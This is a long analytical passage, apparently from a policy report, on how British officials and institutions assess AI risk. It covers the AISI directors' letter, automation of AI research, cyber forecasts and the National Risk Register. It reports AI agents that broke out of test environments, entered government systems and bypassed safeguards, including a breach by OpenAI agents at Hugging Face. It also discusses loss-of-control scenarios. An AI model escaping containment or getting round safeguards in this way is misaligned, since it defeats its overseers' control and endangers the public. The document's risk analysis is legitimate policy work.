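That month Burnham acknowledged in the Commons that AI posed "risks to national security". Members were asking him about a warning from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would threaten the human species within ten years. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* adds that, according to the Financial Times, Anthropic was withholding its latest model from AISI. If so, the government's testers could not examine a model that was among the most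 important for them to test.

A month after McCallum's October 2026 speech, a Commons committee listed loss of control as a risk alongside misuse and cyber attack. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, warned that these risks might outpace the country's ability to understand, monitor and reduce them. It cited agents that had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards.

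The committee listed ten gaps in British rules. Two are especially relevant to loss of control: the lack of mandatory incident reporting, and insufficient controls on how developers train, contain and use models internally. Rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a developer's own testing.

### The letter of 29 November

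The AI Security Institute's directors set out their concerns to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a four-page letter dated 29 November (Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham asked for it to be published, and Downing Street released it the next day.

Their central judgement was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" if development continued as it was going. They believed this but remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months".

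They were more definite about safeguards, writing that current techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" that these would be adequate for much more capable systems. HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German summary of a report by the broadcaster n-tv, adds that, according to the letter, no known method can fully ensure that models always act as their developers intend.

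A lack of evidence that safeguards will work is different from evidence that they will fail. Regulators would still expect the maker of a bridge or a medicine to show that it was safe. Under De Zoete and Burnikell's wording, the government would similarly have to decide whether developers may proceed without such proof.

The central sentence is incomplete by the standards for British intelligence assessments. It contains a hypothesis, but "could" is not a term on the probability yardstick and would fit a 5% chance as well as a 60% one. "Highly uncertain" is closest to a statement of low analytical confidence. AISI is a research body and does not have to write like an intelligence service, but a minister could not use this sentence to compare the likelihood of this danger with that of a ransomware attack.

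The directors drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations, according to the business news site Inc. Russia. The site also reports that using AI to build AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027.

Part of the argument holds even without full automation. If AI systems produce more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave some of the checking to other AI systems. A mistake those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. Developers also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so outsiders could learn about a dangerous capability late.

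### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The AI Security Institute published a companion explainer, *Technical primer*, on the same day as the letter. It distinguishes AI R&D automation, the growing delegation of research work to AI systems, from recursive self-improvement, in which the whole process runs without people. Automation is already under way. Agents write code, fix research software and run experiments, though people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

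Figures that developers shared with AISI show AI's role in their research growing rapidly. Inc. Russia reports that Claude, under human supervision, did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. AI contributed substantially to more than 90% of the company's research work. At OpenAI, the average researcher was managing agents that did almost six eight-hour workdays' worth of work each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year.

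These numbers measure how much work companies give to AI, which is not the same as how much faster research goes. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows the difference. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

Suppose the tasks that Claude led made up 26% of all research time and that it finished them instantly. Research would then go 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace through the wider 90%, AI would have to make all of that work 2.25 times as fast:

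1 / (0.10 + 0.90 / 2.25) = 2.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that agents let a company try many more ideas at once, which could raise the pace further. It also leaves out the time people spend correcting agents' mistakes, which would lower it.

Measures of AI progress show no sustained doubling of its pace so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or roughly 16 points a year. A doubled pace would have meant about 28. The index may lag behind research, because models released in September came from work done months earlier, when AI was doing less of it.

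AISI's cyber tests show faster progress, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* links Burnham's remarks to the shorter doubling time that AISI estimated in February. But Claude was leading less than 1% of Anthropic's research that month, so AI-led research can hardly explain the faster progress. More computing power or better training methods may explain it.

AISI acknowledged several factors that could slow progress, according to Inc. Russia. Developers may run short of computing power or new training data, and models still struggle to interpret ambiguous results without help. Many of the automation figures are the companies' own estimates, and Anthropic said in September that it had used its own models to rate Claude's share of the work. It had not recorded any fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

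The evidence that automation is growing quickly is therefore much stronger than the evidence that self-improvement is close. AISI's warning does not depend on self-improvement being close. The primer points out that faster research could bring forward dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and leave less time to test safeguards, even if people remained involved throughout.

### What the Prime Minister made of it

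On 30 November, Burnham presented the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. He read out the central judgement, including its uncertainty, and said the outlook was not "all doom", The Straits Times reported.

Burnham's own language was stronger. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quotes him as saying that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" as AI advanced towards systems that could build themselves. He went further when speaking to the MPs, saying "We’re at the tipping point", according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which change becomes hard to reverse. The directors' statement that self-improvement had come closer does not establish that such a threshold exists, or that the world has reached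 it.

Downing Street's press statement also left out the words "highly uncertain". It did hedge, saying that "it looks like we could be approaching" the moment when AI development needs little or no human involvement. But a reader who saw only the statement would not know how unsure the government's experts were.

Burnham also went beyond the letter by discussing loss of control alongside attacks by people. He told the committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That may be a good reason to strengthen defences, but it is evidence of misuse, not of AI systems escaping human control.

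His decision to act despite the uncertainty is easier to defend. Ministers often have to prepare for dangers whose probability nobody can estimate well, and waiting for clear proof could leave too little time. He promised to seek a G20 agreement and to chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

WSOC-TV contrasted Burnham's warning with President Donald Trump's statement in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. But Amodei, the head of the leading American developer Anthropic, also urged caution on the day Burnham spoke, saying the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety.

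## Why official assessments and technical findings differ

Burnham sounded more certain of the danger than the AISI directors whose letter he was quoting. Official warnings and technical findings often differ in this way, but they don't always contradict each other. A reader can check by spelling out, for each statement, who acts, with which model, against what target, by what date, and with what safeguards and defences in place. If both statements can be true at once, the two sides have answered different questions.

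| Official position | Technical finding | With the questions aligned |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | AISI, December 2026: two models solved Zero Energy in every completed run | Mostly vanishes, because nobody has shown that real attackers can do this to a company with a security team |
| NCSC, May 2025: skilled attackers will need to stay in the loop until 2027 | The Zero Energy result | Real, because both concern what the tools can do without people |
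| McCallum, October 2026: bioweapons carry the greatest weight among misuses of AI | Hong and colleagues: no significant gain for novices on the core laboratory tasks | Vanishes, because he was ranking future dangers and the trial measured help from 2025 models |
| White House, June 2026: Fable 5 needs export controls | Anthropic: weaker models could do what the jailbreak had unlocked | Partly real, because officials also feared jailbreaks that nobody had found yet |
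| Burnham, November 2026: the world is at a tipping point | AISI: capabilities could outpace control, with high uncertainty | Real, because the two express different levels of certainty about the same evidence |

Of the official judgements discussed here, the NCSC's forecast that people would stay in the loop comes closest to being an error about capability. The forecast depends on what the tools can do rather than on anyone's intentions, so a test can provide evidence against it. Zero Energy provides some, but it is not conclusive because no security team was watching the network.

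Other differences are about policy, and no test could settle them. Burnham and Trump could accept every AISI result and still disagree about international guardrails.

### Intent, adoption and defences

Some official judgements rest on evidence that no model test could produce. In November 2026 Horne said China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure and was best placed to do so, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The NCSC had also observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open-source models instead of building their own, ITPro reported. A test of the best open model is therefore more relevant to an analyst assessing Russia than a test of the best closed one.

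An agency can find evidence that a group has adopted AI only after the group starts using it, whereas institutes often test a model before its release. When models improve quickly, the two kinds of finding will therefore diverge even if both are accurate.

A simple formula shows how much room there is between a test score and a number of attacks:

expected successful attacks = actors with intent × share using AI × attempts per actor × chance of success per attempt

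All the numbers below are invented. Suppose that a model's success rate on a cyber range rises from 15% to 90% in a year, a sixfold increase. The table shows two ways the following year could go.

| | Before | Slow adoption, alert defenders | Fast adoption, cheap attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the cyber range | 15% | 90% | 90% |
| Actors with intent | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Share using AI | 10% | 12% | 40% |
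| Attempts per actor a year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Success per real attempt | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Expected successful attacks | 1 | 1.8 | 48 |

The same test result corresponds to an 80% increase in one case and a 48-fold increase in the other. In the second case, the success rate per real attempt only doubles. Most of the growth comes from more groups trying, and trying more often, as they might if an attack cost a few hundred dollars in computing time.

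Defenders can also reverse the effect. If companies used the same models to fix their own security weaknesses, and the success rate per attempt fell to 1%, the slow-adoption case would produce 0.6 successful attacks, fewer than before the model improved.

The formula leaves out severity and counts only attacks that use AI, some of which would replace attacks the same groups would have carried out anyway. The formula's inputs also affect one another, since a more capable model will probably attract more users.

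### What happens between annual reports

AISI's two estimates of how fast models' cyber time horizons double imply very different growth over one annual reporting cycle:

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times.

On the faster estimate, models at the end of the year can complete tasks almost six times as long as the tasks the analysts had in mind when they wrote.

The length of task a model can complete matters to an attacker mainly when it passes the length of the job the attacker wants done, so a sixfold increase in task length is not a sixfold increase in threat. Suppose breaking into a certain kind of company takes a skilled person ten hours. If models start the year at one hour, they end it at 2.8 or 5.9 hours, depending on the estimate, and still cannot do the job reliably. If they start at four hours, they end at about 11 or 23 hours and can do it on either estimate. The growth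 rate is the same, but it changes what the attacker can do only in the second case. An attack also requires someone who wants to break into such a company and can get hold of the model.

Delay is one of the easier explanations to test, because if it were the whole cause, the gap between official assessments and technical findings should close when the next assessment comes out. The gap partly closed in Britain, where the NCSC was more pessimistic in November 2026 than in May 2025. The American assessment of March 2026 doesn't mention Mythos Preview's success on the cyber range, the Hugging Face breach or GPT-6 Astra because it came out before all three.

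But delay cannot explain that assessment's silence on AI and biological weapons, a connection the Department of Homeland Security had made two years earlier.

Technical findings go out of date too, as the laboratory trial of novices has.

### Secrecy and standards of proof

Secrecy is much harder to test as an explanation, because governments could be withholding strong evidence or very little. Spending gives a rough clue to what ministers privately believe, though not to whether they are right. In October 2026 the British government committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI bots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. Ministers seem to take the danger of runaway agents more seriously than the few cautious sentences in earlier official documents suggest.

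People can also agree on the evidence but need different amounts of it. Researchers usually try to avoid claiming an effect that is not there. A minister has to compare the cost of acting with the cost of being caught unprepared. If a measure costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss, *p*, satisfies

p > C / L.

A £10 million measure that would prevent a £1 billion loss is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 1%. Suppose the evidence points to a chance of about 4%. A researcher might report no significant effect, a British analyst would write "remote chance", and a minister should still pay for the measure. None of them has made a mistake, but a newspaper could easily present them as disagreeing.

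### What national-security professionals believe

Officials and technical experts might also hold different beliefs about AI. The most detailed recent evidence on officials' beliefs comes from a report by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents the answers of 111 people with experience in the field.

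IST invited 350 people to take its survey, finding them through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered each $150. Of those who replied, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, closing the day before Hugging Face disclosed its breach. Most respondents answered online, and 16 were interviewed.

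The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, supported the survey. It also published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Forecasting Research Institute helped design the survey's questions.

More than 70 people responded to the survey. Everyone answered sections on their background, risks and timelines, warfare, and policy. Specialists could also answer sections on cyber security, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. The survey defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and superintelligent systems as significantly surpassing people in all domains.

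| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median 2032; 80% expected them by 2035 |
| When will superintelligent systems follow? | Median 2038; 20 respondents said never |
| Will reliable warning signs precede AGI? | 39% confident, 39% sceptical |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%; 87% said at least 10% |
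| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% said at least 10% |
| What chance of catastrophe is acceptable for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35% said under 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

When asked for the three greatest AI threats to US national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, but only 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. Most official documents also place more emphasis on misuse by adversaries than on gradual loss of agency.

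The respondents also seem to have distinguished losing control from catastrophe. Their median estimate of the chance of losing control was 33%, but about three-quarters put the chance of catastrophe below 10% or gave no figure. The wording may explain part of the wide spread in the estimates for losing control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe it as AI operating outside human control, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release, adds that there would be no way to regain control. The Hugging Face breach might meet the looser description but not the stricter one.

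The survey's most quoted figure is that 61% rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. It covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk above their own limit, and nine put it in the same range. Together, these 34 people are 31% of the full sample, although the foreword refers to "a majority of respondents".

IST also made other figures sound firmer when it reported them. The median estimate of the chance that AI would escape human control was 33%, which is "unlikely" on the British yardstick. The press release said instead that 33% of respondents "expected" this to happen. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen. The press release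 also reported 93% support for "mandatory regulations" on cyber risk, but the question asked about any kind of standard, and only 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. These changes happened inside one organisation within about a week. A test result that passes from an institute to a department, a minister and a newspaper has more chances to change.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report a split between policymakers and technical experts. Their published categories would make one hard to find, because 55% of respondents chose a single category that covers both technology and technology policy. The closest thing to a comparison comes from Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity adviser at Johns Hopkins University quoted by Mauro. She saw more agreement about AI and bioweapons in the survey than in her conversations with people who build biological AI models or have laboratory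 experience. About 70% of respondents to that question thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk or would do so within three years, but at most 25 people answered it. Hopkins's remark suggests that there may be a real disagreement, but it does not measure one.

The sample cannot show what American security officials in general believe, let alone officials elsewhere. People who worry about AI were probably more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions. If everyone answered the question on human control, about 97 people gave a probability of at least 10%. The share of all invitees who would do the same could be anywhere from 28% to 96%, depending on what the other 239 think. A larger sample drawn from the same networks would share their leanings, although the foreword suggests that the sample size guarded against bias.

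Some respondents also seem to have found probabilities difficult. Nineteen gave date forecasts in an impossible order, such as a later year for a 10% chance than for a 50% chance. The survey team corrected the two that were exactly reversed and dropped the outer estimates of the other 17.

The written answers are more useful for explaining why official and technical findings differ. Respondents broadly agreed that the security community underestimates how fast AI is advancing, although some thought it overestimates what current systems can do and how easily the armed forces can use them. Many complained that the government lacks the expertise to test systems itself and has to rely on what companies say. Cybersecurity Dive also singled out this inability to check developers' claims. Officials who can't check a claim may believe it when it is exaggerated or dismiss it when it is accurate.

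### Errors in both directions

In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two errors by American analysts. They did not foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979, and in 2002 they wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In both cases, analysts relied on a plausible assumption that led them to treat contrary evidence as support for their view. They assumed that the Shah would use force if he were in serious trouble, so they found his restraint reassuring. In the Iraqi case, they took the lack of visible weapons as a sign that Saddam Hussein was hiding them.

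An analyst who assumes that AI models always need expert help can dismiss each new test as unrealistic, while one who assumes that models hide their abilities can treat a test that finds no dangerous abilities as proof of deception. Analysts can partly guard against both errors by deciding in advance what result would change their judgement.

Richard Betts, another political scientist, argued in a 1978 article that intelligence failures are inevitable, and that the people who receive intelligence cause more of the worst failures than analysts do. Better analysis therefore cannot prevent them all. Issuing warnings on weaker evidence produces more false alarms, and people who have heard several may ignore the next.

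Scholars use the term threat inflation for claims that go beyond what a disinterested analysis would support. In a 2004 study of the American case for invading Iraq, Chaim Kaufmann listed several signs of it, including worst-case claims on many unrelated points and stricter scrutiny of reassuring evidence than of alarming evidence.

Agencies have some reason to overstate threats. A missed attack can lead to a public inquiry, while officials and voters soon forget a false alarm. Warnings can also help an agency win funding. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a ransomware forecast on 3 November that used the term "highly likely", according to The Straits Times and Infosecurity Magazine. In his speech that day, Horne spoke more loosely of "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. The headline of the NCSC's own news page, *Cyber chief*, omitted the probability and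 described the country as "facing" such attacks within two years. The page's summary called for urgent investment in resilience.

Two facts weaken the case that self-interest explains the warning. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the government had announced new money for cyber defence and AISI on 24 October, ten days before the warning. Horne also wanted other organisations to spend more on their own systems, which would not add to the NCSC's budget.

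Governments and developers can also have incentives to reassure. A government that has promised to win the AI race may not welcome an assessment that gives reasons to slow down, and a developer has reason to play down a weakness in its safeguards. Technical institutes have interests too. AISI received an extra £120 million in the October announcement and would find it harder to ask for more if its tests showed little danger.

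McCallum has acknowledged the dangers of both understating and exaggerating the risk. In 2025 he described himself as "on the whole, a tech optimist" but said it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm, according to The Independent. A year later he said he was "not easy to alarm, and neither is my organisation", Rediff reported. But these remarks are not evidence that MI5 has judged AI correctly.

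Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation don't fit the NCSC's record well, because its formal forecasts have erred mainly by underestimating what models would soon be able to do. Burnham came closer to exaggerating the threat, particularly when discussing the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, although The Straits Times reported that he also said he did not wish to be alarmist.

Later events will not always show who was right. If enough hospitals and power companies repair their systems because of the NCSC's warning, there may be no AI-powered ransomware attack on them by 2028. The forecast would then look exaggerated, even though the warning had helped prevent one.

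## From threat assessment to planning scenario

Hospitals, councils and emergency services have to prepare before anyone knows whether a warning is right. An analyst's judgement about a ransomware gang is of limited use to them, because they need to know what an attack would do to their services and how long the damage would last.

In Britain this information comes from the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which covers the most serious risks to the country, and from its public version, the National Risk Register. The current register was published on 14 July 2026. It contains 95 risks, of which 87 are standalone and eight are linked scenarios, according to the UK government's guide.

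### How a risk gets its scores

Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which assesses its likelihood and impact. For the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office also consulted the devolved administrations, government scientists, universities and industry about which risks to include. A department that owns a cyber risk can draw on the NCSC's judgements.

The owner describes the risk as a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the most severe version that planners consider plausible enough to prepare for. In the pandemic scenario, for example, up to half the population falls ill from an unknown pathogen. A real pandemic could be milder or worse, but a health service needs one set of figures to plan around. Panels of experts from industry, local services, charities and universities then challenge the assessment.

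Every scenario gets separate scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. The likelihood bands below come from the 2026 guide. The impact figures come from press accounts of several editions. *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the figures for "moderate", Telecoms Tech News gives those for "significant" in 2023, and ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* gives the rest.

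| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Approximate meaning of the impact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | Tens of millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | Between minor and moderate |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | Up to 200 deaths and 400 casualties; hundreds of millions of pounds |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | Up to 1,000 deaths and 2,000 casualties; billions of pounds |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 deaths; tens of billions of pounds |

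Officials assess impact in seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The overall score depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so an attack that kills nobody can still rank high if it does enough economic damage.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines likelihood as the chance that the whole scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. Smaller attacks do not count towards it, however many there are.

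The different time spans for malicious and other risks, two years and five, also affect the score. Suppose that an attack using AI and an accident caused by AI each have a 1.5% chance of happening in any one year. The attack's likelihood is

1 − 0.985² ≈ 3.0%,

and the accident's is

1 − 0.985⁵ ≈ 7.3%.

The attack scores 3 and the accident 4, though both are equally likely in any given year.

The bands' labels can also confuse people who read both registers and intelligence assessments. The guide calls a likelihood of 5–25% "High", while Muncaster calls the same band "highly unlikely". A 5–25% likelihood is high compared with other national emergencies, most of which are rare. An event that British intelligence analysts call "unlikely" (about 25–35%) would generally fall in the register's top band.

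### What changed in July 2026

The guide describes seven new risks. Three concern digital systems that fail or that someone attacks:

- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- disruption to data infrastructure
- "digital resilience failure", which builds on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024

The others are a cyber attack on water infrastructure, interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) also gives the total as seven but includes cyber attacks on police systems. This may be the criminal justice entry under another name, or one of the counts may be wrong.

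According to Muncaster, the three new cyber-attack scenarios all have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. The scenario for data infrastructure is a sophisticated attack on one or more shared data centres. Services would take days or weeks to recover, and restoring the information could take years. In the water scenario, an attacker uses destructive software to make a company lose control of its systems, and recovery could take several months.

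The guide's matrix plots digital resilience failure as a single point, a significant risk with a likelihood of 5–25%. Muncaster reports a much wider range of uncertainty that this point does not show, from 1% to over 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact.

The Cabinet Office linked the new cyber risks to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. The guide treats AI as a factor that can worsen other risks, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch, and not as one of the new risks in its own right.

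### AI as a chronic risk

The guide also classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. AI has had this label since it first appeared in the register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported at the time.

The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks under seven themes. The Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science designed it to be used alongside the register, which remains the main assessment of acute risks, meaning sudden events that need an emergency response. Whenever officials update the register, the owner of each acute risk must give evidence of how chronic risks such as AI could make that risk worse.

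This arrangement works fairly well for AI-assisted cyber attacks, because a cyber attack is already an acute risk with an owner and a scenario. It works badly for loss of control, because the guide lists no scenario in which an AI system escapes its operators' control, even though that could cause a sudden emergency.

In February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the register's next edition would include one. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) included loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say whether the next edition would include one, nor did he describe DSIT's scenarios or give their scores. The classified assessment may also contain such a scenario, since the government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public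 version.

If the scenarios stay in DSIT's register, the department that knows most about AI can keep them up to date. But a hospital or fire service that plans from the public register would not learn what DSIT expects such an incident to look like.

### From the register to local plans

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires emergency services, councils and other main responders to assess the risk of emergencies from time to time, as Hillingdon Council's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register* explains. In England, these responders work together in 38 local resilience forums. In 2023, the forums could use both the classified assessment and the public one, according to the Cabinet Office.

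Each forum adapts the national list to its own area. Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) uses the same five likelihood bands as the national register, so its planners can compare their scores directly with the government's. But the forum finished its matrix in April 2026, three months before the national update.

The guide gives examples of local priorities for every forum. Most are about floods, transport and industrial sites. Only those for Gloucestershire and Nottinghamshire include cyber security, and none mention AI. These priorities are sensible for services that deal with such events regularly, but the absence of AI suggests that national concern about it has not yet had much effect on local planning.

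### An attack on a hospital network

Suppose a ransomware gang uses an AI agent to break into the network that 12 hospitals share. The hospitals lose their patient records, test results and appointment systems for three weeks. Planners estimate that 60 people die because of delayed treatment, 250 suffer other harm and the attack costs £400 million. This impact is moderate on the register's scale. All figures in this example are invented.

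If gangs make *n* serious attempts in two years, and each has an independent chance *q* of causing the full scenario, the likelihood that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The same formula applies to repeated runs of an AI agent.

| Case | Attempts in two years | Chance per attempt | Likelihood | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs without AI | 40 | 0.2% | 7.7% | 4 | 3 |
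| AI doubles the attempts | 80 | 0.2% | 14.8% | 4 | 3 |
| AI also doubles the chance of success | 80 | 0.4% | 27.4% | 5 | 3 |
| One campaign stops 60 hospitals at once | 80 | 0.05% | 3.9% | 3 | 4 |

In the second case, the danger almost doubles but the score stays the same. In the third, the score rises by one to 5, where it would stay even if the attack became almost certain.

The response plan is the same in the first three cases, because the hospitals lose the same systems for the same length of time. Staff need paper forms, a way to get urgent test results and an agreement that neighbouring hospitals will take ambulances.

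A higher likelihood raises the amount worth spending on prevention, even when it makes no difference to the emergency plan. An £80 million programme that would prevent the whole £400 million loss is worth its cost once the likelihood passes 80 / 400 = 20%, so it would be worth funding in the third case but not in the second.

The fourth case is the least likely, but it requires a different plan. Suppose that 60 hospitals are out of action, 500 people die and the cost reaches £3 billion. Ambulances cannot go to the next hospital if it has also lost its systems, and there may not be enough specialists to repair every network at once. AI could make such an attack more plausible, because a gang can run many copies of an agent at the same time. Planners should therefore ask technical testers whether AI changes the size and speed of an attack, as well as how often it succeeds.

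The scores can also fail to reflect AI's effect on biological weapons. The register has three scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and the most severe is already rated catastrophic, with a likelihood of no more than 1%. If AI raised the likelihood of such a scenario from 0.3% to 0.9%, the risk would triple, but neither the likelihood score nor the impact score would change.

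### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee separately assesses risks to the financial system. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that advances in frontier AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. The committee was particularly concerned about AI agents and open-weight models.

The Bank, unlike the guide to the register, also cited the difficulty of controlling AI systems themselves. It said recent incidents had shown how hard it was to align and control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents. It added that financial firms were becoming more closely connected because they relied on the same technologies and providers.

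AI agents at different institutions could make a market much less stable without an attacker or a malfunction. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee examined what might happen if such agents responded to similar information. If many agents sold the same asset after the same bad news, the fall in its price could prompt further sales, even if each agent was doing what its owner wanted.

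In May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly warned that current frontier models' cyber capabilities already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reported that in July the Bank said it was unclear whether better AI helped attackers or defenders more. The Bank also expected financial firms to need more frequent software updates, which can themselves disrupt services. Updating faster to defend against hackers could therefore make accidental outages more likely, and the national register scores these outages separately from cyber attacks.

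By September the committee was citing the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents as further reasons for firms to prepare, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*.

The Bank covers one sector and publishes its main assessment twice a year, so it can respond to new evidence faster than the register can. Its November summary would show a bank's managers where to look for weaknesses. But the summary gives no probability for an AI-related crisis and no scenario with deaths, costs or recovery times, so a local resilience forum could not put the warning on its risk matrix.

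### Canada and the United States

Canada relies more on the experience of people who have dealt with disasters. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* describes how officials gather evidence in sessions with federal, provincial and local governments, Indigenous organisations, universities, businesses and charities. This should work well for wildfires and floods, which many participants will have seen, but it helps less with advanced AI because few communities have yet dealt with an emergency caused by AI.

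The United States has a Strategic National Risk Assessment, but local planners may have seen little of it. In *Email text March 2023*, which he described as a whistleblower disclosure, Janca (2023) claimed that the assessment's unclassified documentation should have gone to every emergency manager in the country in 2015 but "got buried instead". This is one man's account, but if it is accurate, many American planners have lacked the link between national assessment and local plans that Britain's register provides.

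### Can a register keep up with AI?

Critics have said for several years that Britain is badly prepared for AI. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), from two British research centres, called the country "inadequately resilient" to AI's risks. The same year, Arun Kumar of the software company ManageEngine told Telecoms Tech News that the register had to keep up with how quickly cyber attacks were evolving. His company sells security products, but the events of 2026 support his view. Hugging Face disclosed the breach by OpenAI's agents two days after the new register came out. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating and the Zero Energy results followed within five months.

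The government says it does not wait for a new edition to revise its assessment. Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, told Parliament that officials keep both the classified assessment and the register under continual review, and encourage policymakers to look for linked and compound risks at every update. The UK government (2026) describes its approach as "agile" in a progress report on its resilience plans. Public editions have become more frequent, appearing in 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026, but outsiders cannot check how quickly officials revise the classified version.

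Governments plan for events that nobody can predict by preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. This approach suits hospitals, because their patients need the same care whether a criminal, an AI agent or a faulty update has stopped the network.

The case for a general plan is less convincing for loss of control, because the cause affects the response. In the Hugging Face breach, only OpenAI could shut down the agents, and it did not know at first that they were its own. A general plan for a computer outage would not tell officials which developer to call, or what to do if the developer did not know the agents were its own.

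The Government Office for Science also offers policymakers five possible futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes them as ranging from slower progress than expected to a rapid take-off with widespread job losses and "severe risks". Policymakers can use them to test whether a policy would work in very different conditions, but they are too broad for a hospital to estimate how many days it might have to work without computers. They can also be slow to appear, since the office developed its first set in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025.

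The pandemic entry suggests that the register could include a loss-of-control scenario even though no such emergency has happened. Officials do not know which pathogen will cause the next pandemic, but they have chosen an infection rate and given the scenario a score. They have past pandemics to guide them, whereas loss of control has no precedent, so estimating its likelihood would be much closer to guesswork. The consequences would be easier to estimate. Planners could assume, for example, that an uncontrolled agent disables a major cloud provider for a week while the agent's developer tries to find every copy of it. Hospitals and councils could prepare for that without agreeing on how likely it is.

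## Plans, exercises and emergency arrangements

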